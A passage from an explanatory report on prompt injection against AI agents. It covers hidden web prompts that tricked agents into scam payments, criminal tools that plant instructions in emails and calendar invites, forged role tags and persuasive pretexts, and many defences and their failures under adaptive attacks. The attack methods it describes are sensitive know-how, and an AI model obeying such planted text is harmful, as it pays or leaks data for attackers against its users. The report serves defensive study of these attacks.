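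Zscaler says its results show "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place in a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. The attacker's wallet had received some real payments, though SC Media reports none matched the small sum requested on the site. They may have come from earlier scams. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

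OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists financial losses from the two campaigns, but Zscaler's report shows no loss caused by an agent. Anyone who counts such entries as successful attacks will overestimate the harm.

Adding up the security companies' reports would also count some attacks twice. The shoe shop in Unit 42's report is on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake Python library, so both companies may have found the same attacker.

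### Tools for sale to criminals

The August 2026 reports that criminals were developing injection tools trace to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

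These tools mostly offer ways to deliver instructions to an agent. One hides white text on a white background, and another puts instructions in the description of an image in an advert. The instructions can be very simple. In one PDF, the attacker orders the agent to stop its work and send every spreadsheet to an email address, though Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read that part of the file. The calendar tool comes closer to persuasion by presenting the instructions as a meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the instructions without the user doing anything.

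Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental. It had not established that criminals were using them widely, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). It suspects most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking agents while deceiving people still works so well. If so, the crude injections now on the web may be a poor guide to what criminals will write once agents control more money.

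## Filters and training: which kind they stop

Format-level injections seem easier to fix than persuasion-level ones. A forged role tag works best when it contains the exact reserved tokens that the model associates with a change of speaker, and software can find an exact string every time. Software can also decode many kinds of encoded text. An email claiming that the finance team needs a file by noon contains no fixed string to search for. Many emails like it are genuine, so a filter would have to detect a lie without knowing who the sender is or what the finance team wants.

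This argument is right about exact tokens and known encodings, but it is weaker for attacks that only loosely imitate a trusted format, because a loose imitation has no exact marker either. After training, at least one recent model, Claude Opus 5, is also still vulnerable to forged turns, even though it ignores plain commands.

Damianakis and Psounis pair each class of injection with the defences that should counter it.

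| PIAtlas class | Kind | Defences that should counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | Format | Delimiters, marking of untrusted text, separate input channels |
| Obfuscation | Format | Decoding and normalising text, filters for encoded or improbable text |
| Social engineering | Persuasion | Training against persuasion, checking claims of authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | Persuasion | Training that holds across invented situations, limits on personas |
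| Instruction manipulation | Neither | Instruction-hierarchy training, detecting drift from the user's task |

Ordinary software can provide much of the defence against format-level attacks. Defending against persuasion-level attacks requires either a model with better judgement or a way to check the attacker's claim against another source. These are predictions based on how each kind of attack works, and some fail when researchers test them.

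### Escaping tokens and normalising text

Token escaping happens before the model reads the text. When outside text, such as a web page, contains a turn marker, the software encodes the marker as ordinary characters instead of a reserved token. Only the developer's code can then produce the reserved token, a guarantee much like the one parameterised queries give a database.

Escaping should stop exact forgeries of role tags but not persuasion. Zhan and colleagues' experiments support the first claim, since forged markers were much less effective on most models when they arrived as ordinary text. Few web pages contain these markers for innocent reasons, so escaping them should rarely interfere with useful work. But escaping exact tags leaves imitations in place, and Chang and colleagues found that imitations still made attacks more successful than plain text did.

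Escaping also doesn't help when the trusted format has no reserved tokens. Choi and colleagues forged email records with ordinary punctuation, and the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied relied only on writing style.

Normalisation is a defence against encoded text. A program deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters with standard ones and decodes common encodings, then passes the result to a filter. This should stop an attacker from using a known encoding to hide a command the filter would otherwise recognise. It fails if the model can decode something the program can't, as happened with the encrypted page that misled Grok. PIAtlas also counts translation and rewording as obfuscation, but neither has a single plain form that a program could restore.

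A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds highly improbable, such as long strings of random characters, without decoding it. Persuasive prose is fluent and therefore probable, so the filter will rarely catch it.

### Marking and separating untrusted text

Even with perfect escaping, the model has to treat a tool result as information. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, marks the untrusted text. In the version that Chang and colleagues tested, the software puts each tool result between markers and adds an instruction to disregard any instructions there. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result to remind the model of its task. Neither method depends on how the attacker writes, so both could work against either kind of injection. But they rely on the model to respect a label, and Ye and colleagues found with probes that style can outweigh a genuine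 tag.

StruQ (structured queries) combines a filter with fine-tuning. The developer puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, with reserved tokens between them. The filter deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The filter guarantees protection only against forged boundaries. The fine-tuning should help against both format-level and persuasion-level attacks, but without a guarantee.

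SecAlign keeps the separate fields and replaces the fine-tuning with preference training. Each example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a good answer *y*₊ that does what the user asked, and a bad answer *y*₋ that does what the attacker asked. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that limits how far the model moves from π₀. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad one less likely, than before training. Nothing in the formula refers to forged tags or to arguments. Which kind the model learns to resist depends on the injections in the training examples and on how well the lesson carries over to others.

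*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) tested these methods on AgentDojo's standard template. On the small model Llama-3-8B, StruQ and SecAlign both cut attack success from 10.9% to zero. But they also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, from 35% to 18% with StruQ and to 24% with SecAlign. Meta SecAlign, a later version built on Llama 3.3 70B, cut attack success from 22.1% to 0.8% and raised task completion from 60% to 78%, largely because the training also taught the model to write tool calls without syntax errors. The template combines format with persuasion, so these results can't show which of the two the models learned to resist.

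### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training should in principle stop both kinds, because the model learns never to take orders from a tool result, whatever the wording. But the model can only apply this rule if it recognises the text as a tool result, and forged formats make the text look like something else. Edelman and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen suggests that training mainly against one kind of attack may leave the other working.

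Developers have tried to broaden the training by generating attacks automatically. For what it calls "model hardening", Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information, placed them in realistic scenarios, and fine-tuned Gemini to carry on with the user's original request. According to SecurityWeek, the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Hardening may not explain the whole drop, because the two generations differ in other ways, and an attack that still succeeds more than half the time is a serious threat.

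### Classifiers and the ChatInject tests

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads each tool result before the agent does. Its developer trains it on harmless text and known injections. It then scores each new text, and the software withholds any text whose score passes a threshold. A classifier should do best against attacks that look unusual, such as forged role tags on a web page.

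Chang and colleagues tested five defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3, using the four injections from their main experiment: a command and a persuasive dialogue, each with and without forged role tags. Two of the defences were classifiers, one from Protect AI and the other Lakera Guard. The other three were prompt-based: a warning in the prompt, delimiters around tool results, and repetition of the user's request.

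The prompt-based defences did not help much. Even with them in place, attacks with forged tags succeeded more often than the plain-text versions did on undefended models. This comparison doesn't show how much the defences reduced the tags' advantage.

The classifiers lowered the success of all four injections, but they caught the dialogue more often when it had forged tags than when it was plain text. The tagged dialogue was the stronger attack on Qwen-3 without a defence, but the plain-text version was stronger once a classifier was added. The tags were the only difference between the two, so they must have made the attack easier to detect.

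This is the best controlled evidence that filters stop format-level attacks more easily than persuasion-level ones. It doesn't cover all persuasion, because even the plain-text dialogue was an invented conversation laid out like a transcript. The experiment didn't include an ordinary email with a plausible pretext, which would probably be even harder to detect.

The classifiers also block a lot of useful work. When one flags anything in a tool result, the software removes the whole result, leaving the agent with nothing to continue with. Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and an agent reads 20 of them, the agent will lose at least one about 18% of the time.

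A prompt-based defence can work better against persuasion than against other attacks. In the SEA study, a safety instruction stopped nearly all persuasion attacks on GPT-5.4 but was much less effective once the attacker added blunt commands. This is the opposite of what the argument for fixing format predicts, although the added commands did not use forged tags.

He and colleagues compared more defences on Llama 3.3 70B. The first attack in the table is a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, and the second is AgentDojo's template.

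| Defence | Success of override order | Success of AgentDojo template | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 22.1% | 59.8% |
| Protect AI classifier | 0.0% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 7.7% | 16.1% | 45.7% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 1.7% | 0.1% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 3.4% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 4.5% | 12.1% | 56.5% |
| Spotlighting | 7.7% | 21.7% | 66.3% |

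He et al. conclude that defences that recognise familiar orders often fail against requests framed as routine work. The results for Spotlighting and Protect AI's classifier fit this conclusion. Spotlighting stopped about a third of the override attacks and almost none of the others. But PIGuard and PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose language model to delete injected instructions, were more effective against the AgentDojo template than against the override attacks.

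The two attacks also have different success rates before any defence is added, which can make a defence look selective when it isn't. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the override order succeeded only 1.5% of the time, against 33.0% for the AgentDojo template. If almost no overrides succeed on that model with a defence in place, the defence has done very little, because the model's training already stopped nearly all of them.

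### What happens when the attacker adapts

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead let attackers study each defence and keep revising their attacks. They tested 12 published defences, ten against injection and two against jailbreaks. Most were originally reported to keep attack success close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

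For agents, the researchers mainly used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One language model proposed an injection, the defended agent ran, and another model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The search then built on its best attempts, making up to 800 per scenario. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Tasks Gemini completed without an attack |
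|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool result, not the user.

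Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the generation of models that Google had hardened, but when it had no other defence, the search broke every scenario, typically within 13 attempts. GPT-5 Mini would have looked immune if tested with the fixed attack alone, which never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search broke 75% of scenarios on the undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. This holds for Gemini in these results, but Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce over 80 scenarios. However, the search results vary from run to run, and the researchers expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

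They don't count successful attacks by kind, but they publish one successful injection for each of the two models under each of the eight conditions in the table, 16 in all. Under PIAtlas's rules, all 16 give a reason in ordinary words, such as a policy or a step needed to finish the user's task. Seven also imitate a system notice, a code comment or a configuration entry.

| Condition | Examples | Reason in plain prose only | Reason plus system-like format |
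|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Model Armor | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No defence, Spotlighting, sandwiching and MELON | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The three open classifiers seem to have pushed the search away from format and towards ordinary prose, as the argument predicts, though Model Armor doesn't fit this pattern at all. Nasr and colleagues explain that many of the successful texts aren't obviously harmful, so a classifier that sees them out of context can't flag them without also flagging many harmless ones. But there are only 16 examples, some are hard to classify, and the proposals all came from one language model with its own writing style.

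StruQ, by contrast, failed against forged system prompts, which its separate fields should make it best at stopping. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make the model print a fixed phrase, and the attacker succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by impersonating a system prompt. Deleting the reserved tokens evidently wasn't enough, because the model still responded to text that read like a system prompt. Preference training may have the same problem. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues don't say which kind of text defeated it.

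Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout training did help. Google's hardening is closer to that approach than StruQ's.

A defence that a persistent attacker can beat may still stop many others. In the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, although participants eventually found 69 attacks that beat it across all models. That reduction matters much more when the attacker can send only one email and never sees the agent's response than when he can first test his text on a copy of the same product. But contest results varied a lot, and attacks on several models succeeded more often with PromptGuard or Spotlighting than without, probably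 because different people attacked the defended and undefended versions.

### Tracing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues developed, doesn't try to decide whether a text is malicious. It tests whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the text had no power to give orders. Each time the agent proposes a call, the software goes through four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts but lose their force as instructions.
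2. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same history but the rewritten results.
3. The software checks whether the same call appears, and if only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call still serves the user's request.
4. If the call has survived, it runs. If not, the software blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

He and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as the control effect of the tool results on a call *c*:

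CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original results, and *p*₀ is the probability when the results supply only information. Suppose an agent forwards an inbox with probability 0.8 after reading an email but 0.01 after reading a neutral version. The control effect is log 80, or about 4.4. If the user had asked the agent to forward the inbox, the two probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85, giving an effect of about 0.06. Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses whether the call survives as a rough substitute.

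The rewriting has three levels, which correspond loosely to format and persuasion. The first turns structured data into ordinary sentences. The second also turns direct address into reported speech, so an order to the reader becomes a statement that the text contains an order. The third also weakens the reasons given for acting.

With only the first level, which removes the attack's format, AgentDojo attacks that name the agent's tools still succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, because an order in ordinary sentences could still hijack the agent. Adding the second level reduced this to zero. That left no successful attacks for the third level to stop, so the test can't show whether weakening the attack's reasons helps.

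AttriGuard also did well against adaptive attacks. He et al. used a version of Nasr et al.'s search that incorporated knowledge of how each defence worked, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded in 6.6% of scenarios with AttriGuard, 29.5% with PromptArmor, 52.5% with PIGuard and 82.0% with MELON. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase the rate with AttriGuard. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rate with AttriGuard was 9.8%.

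Every attack that beat AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a certain website. An agent might reasonably visit a site to learn more about its task, so the attacker could replace the commands with a mention that the site had more information. The text then had neither a forged format nor an explicit order, and rewriting it removed nothing important. Such text is close to persuasion because it works by making the action seem useful. It also limits the attacker to actions that plausibly fit the user's request, and visiting a website is much less harmful than sending someone the contents of the user's inbox.

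Forged facts are likely to be a bigger problem. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves factual content by design, so a comment forged in a project maintainer's name would probably survive as a report of what the maintainer said. AttriGuard acknowledges that its method can't check whether content is authentic. It also leaves out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, because the attacker wanted only a text answer or the user had told the agent to do whatever an outside document said.

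These adaptive results come from AttriGuard's own developers, and other teams may find stronger attacks. In the developers' tests, the same kind of search broke only 24.6% of scenarios with Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The smaller limit on attempts can't easily explain this gap, because Nasr and colleagues' successful searches against that model took a median of 37 attempts. AttriGuard also slows agents, raising the average time per task on Gemini from about 11 seconds to 32.

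### Injection results in recent system cards

Developers report their own tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. The figures below cover models from February to August 2026, and both companies have since released newer ones.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
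| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | Average over attempts | 0.05% |
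| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Indirect injection | Average over attempts | 2.94–3.77% |

According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's card, every attempt against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but persistent attackers usually succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. Safeguards helped, but these attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

Later models did much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.41% on Fable 5. The Decoder reports rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had a slightly higher rate of 2.8%. Resistance to injection therefore doesn't depend only on general ability.

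OpenAI generated its GPT-5.6 attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that the percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. Even a low rate can matter if an attacker can retry. If 20 attempts each had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one would succeed 54% of the time. Attempts against the same agent tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure is probably lower.

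These results separate attacks by where the agent works, how many attempts the attacker gets, whether safeguards are on, or whether the attack is direct or indirect. None separates forged formats from persuasive prose, so a low average success rate could hide a high rate for one kind.

Outside tests of Opus 5 suggest this is a real possibility, since forged turns often hijacked the model in both Fisher's trials and Edelman and colleagues' experiments. Those researchers wrote their own attacks and tested the model outside Anthropic's products, so their results don't contradict the zero in Anthropic's browser test. But the results make it hard to believe that training has solved format-level injection and left only persuasion as a problem.

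Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash also shows why a breakdown by kind would be useful, since the automated attacker did better when limited to forged turns than when free to use any technique. OpenAI cautions about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same is true of an injection test whose attacker may never have tried the kind of text that works best.

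## Limiting what an agent can do

Containment limits what an agent can do or send. Unlike filters and training, which need a model to get something right, these limits hold even after an attack has fooled the model. If a payment system accepts only registered suppliers, it will refuse to pay a stranger's account whether the agent fell for a forged role tag or an emotional appeal. On this view, an agent's access matters more than whether the attacker uses formatting or persuasion.

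### What an attacker needs

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the best-known version of this view in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. A single email tool can supply all three, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

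Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route that carried the data out. But vendors can't protect users who connect tools from several sources and recreate the dangerous combination themselves. Users can sometimes remove one of the conditions in that combination on their own. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode that works without the user's passwords (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

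Willison's conditions describe data theft, but an agent that can delete files or pay bills can do damage without revealing anything private. OpenAI therefore uses a broader test, source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. Developers look for paths from a source to a sink and put a safeguard on each. OpenAI favours this approach against attacks that resemble social engineering because a safeguard at the sink, unlike a filter, doesn't have to detect a lie.

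### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose restricting an agent once it has read untrusted input, so that the input cannot trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
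|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The contents of those calls, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
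| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it | The values the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Earlier steps, such as a database search |

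CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code designs with checks on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
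4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. The planner never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to message Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a group chat. The program reads the chat, extracts the address and sends the message. If someone has planted an instruction in the chat to forward the user's inbox, the agent won't follow it, because the program has no step for forwarding mail. But the planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy against messaging addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but the agent would then need approval to use Bob's real address too.

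### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a much older security technique in which software labels data and carries the labels along as the data changes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the version for agents. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the software gives *z* the combined label

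ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔ means taking the stricter of the two. Anything with an untrusted ingredient becomes untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Two policies cover most tools. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it. The permitted-flow policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two, so an agent can still email a report to a colleague after reading a stranger's web page if the colleague has permission to read everything in the report.

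In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a more flexible system. Its planner can read a stored value, but the software then treats everything the planner decides as untrusted. Agents with memory need labels that last between requests, because otherwise text planted during one request could trigger an action in a later one. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to such agents.

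### Guarding one way out

OpenAI's Safe Url check protects only one sink, the loading of a web address that carries the user's data to an attacker. EchoLeak used this route. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a crawler that has no access to users' conversations and builds an index of public addresses. Before the agent loads an address, the software looks for an exact match in the index. If it finds one, the agent can proceed, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because such sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and people learn to click through frequent warnings.

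The check doesn't examine the attack's wording, so it should work as well against a compliance pretext as against a forged user turn. But it covers only leaks through web addresses, so it doesn't stop an agent from emailing the same data. OpenAI also warns that the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

### What the limits cost

The benchmark *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much useful work agents can still do under such limits. Its 60 tasks force an agent to change its plan partway through, for instance because a checkout page requires a login first. The attacks used AgentDojo's standard template. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

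| Limit | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | Disables tools the request doesn't seem to need | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance and tracks data | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions as the agent works | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 36.7% | 1.1% |

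CaMeL's perfect security is worth little here, because the agent did no useful work. Older results looked much better partly because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. But AgentDyn is close to a worst case. Every task requires replanning, and Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, the usual way to handle an action that a policy can't approve.

Kolluri and colleagues count how often an agent needs human approval. Information-flow control can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they point out that this figure compares an agent working alone with one that has no restrictions. Many real products ask for approval before every consequential action. On the model o3-mini, an agent that did so needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies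 into account when planning, completed 59% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with copies of GitLab and Reddit. Injections diverted the unprotected agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the researchers assumed that the person asked to approve actions would reject every harmful one.

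Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to contain because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for the screens it might encounter. The planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

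### Do the limits stop both kinds equally?

In principle, a limit on tool calls should stop both kinds of injection equally well, because it doesn't depend on why the agent made the call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this claim with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and limits but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one couldn't also leak.

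Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The attacker in the proof can choose which text the model will treat as an instruction, so the proof applies equally to forged tags and persuasive arguments. If the software withdraws the tools any later, a leak can happen first.

The theorem holds only if the plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted and each injection can trigger only one call. The theorem covers leaks but not other damage, such as deleted files. The limit can also make an agent useless, since an assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

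Experiments provide much less evidence that the two kinds of attack do equally well. AgentDyn's template combines format with persuasion, and neither AgentDyn nor WASP reports separate results for the two. The theoretical argument also assumes that the labels are correct. A forged sender in the body of an email doesn't affect the label if software assigns it by the account that delivered the email. But if a model reads the text to decide who sent it, the attacker can get a trusted label by forging the sender, which gives format-level attacks an advantage.

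### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company's agent reads supplier emails and can pay invoices. Every Friday, a manager asks it to pay the invoices that arrived that week. An attacker could use either kind of injection to pursue each of the aims below.

| Attacker's aim | Forged format | Persuasion | Plan fixed in advance | Account and amount from company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a copy of the price list | Fake user message orders the agent to send it | Email says an auditor needs it | Stops both | Doesn't apply |
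| Get a payment without an invoice | Fake user message orders it | Email from a supposed finance director calls it urgent | Stops both | Stops both |
| Redirect a real supplier's payment | Fake email record shows the supplier giving new bank details | Polite notice says the supplier has changed banks | Stops neither | Stops both |
| Get paid for undelivered goods | Fake record shows a delivery | Supplier makes an excuse for the missing paperwork | Stops neither | Stops neither |

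With a fixed plan, the program extracts the account number and amount from each invoice and pays it. It has no step for sending out a price list or making a payment without an invoice, so both versions of the first two attacks fail. But an attacker can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns.

Nikolaou and colleagues include a rule that would stop this by letting the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. Applied strictly, the rule would block every payment here, because the invoices arrive by email. The company can avoid this by having the program go through the company's list of open orders. The program then takes the account and amount from company records, and uses the emails only to check whether the supplier has sent an invoice for that order.

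An attacker can now change only a yes or no. A false yes might get a real supplier paid too early or for goods that never arrived, but it can't send money to a stranger. Under a stricter policy, the program would treat even that answer as untrusted and ask a person. If the company's warehouse system records deliveries, the program can check those records too, which stops both versions of the last attack.

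Safe Url would add protection if the agent also opened links in the emails. A spending cap would limit any remaining losses. With a cap of $5,000 a week, an attack that goes unnoticed for four weeks can't cost more than $20,000.

### False content and permitted decisions

Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest of these designs protect only the agent's control flow and data flow. An attacker can therefore try to get the agent to make a bad decision within its permissions.

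Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends products based on customer reviews. If a separate model reads each review, a malicious review can't harm a rival product, but it can still boost the product it reviews. An ordinary fake review can do the same. Similarly, a coding agent that reviews proposed changes has permission to approve them, so limiting its tools won't stop it from approving a harmful change that comes with a convincing explanation.

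This gap helps persuasion attacks more than format attacks. A forged user turn may still make the quarantined model give the answer the attacker wants, but better training or escaping could prevent that. A false explanation can work even on a model that correctly identifies its source, because judging the explanation is part of the model's task.

An attacker gains more from a forged format when the agent only has to recognise something. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed a branch of its own plan to the attacker's site. The attack didn't need a new action or an argument. Extra checks by other models didn't reliably separate fake notices from real ones.

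### Forged values that pass the checks

A label records where a value came from but doesn't show whether it is true. For example, if a company trusts an online portal where suppliers enter their own bank details, a false account number entered there will pass every permission check. Agent data injection exploits a similar weakness when a model has to infer from raw text where one record ends and the next begins.

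Format-level attacks benefit more from this gap than persuasion-level attacks, because the attacker needs a value that looks like a genuine field, and an argument adds little. Software that keeps the sender and the body in separate fields removes much of this advantage. Role tags don't help the attacker here, because the agent is already doing what the user asked.

Independent records also help against false values, but less against false reasons. In one set of tests in *ClawSafety* (2026), all 12 versions of a web page with false figures failed because the agent used the figures in its own files instead. The researchers succeeded only when they appealed to regulatory or security consequences instead of trying to replace the data.

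### People who approve misleading requests

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, most designs leave the decision to a person. Nolan reports, for example, that Atlas has a Watch mode that prompts users to confirm payments and messages. Such requests protect users only if they read them and can tell what they are approving.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an Anthropic test described by the blog Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier caught 89%. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The test wasn't specific to injections, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing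 manual review with automatic review by default.

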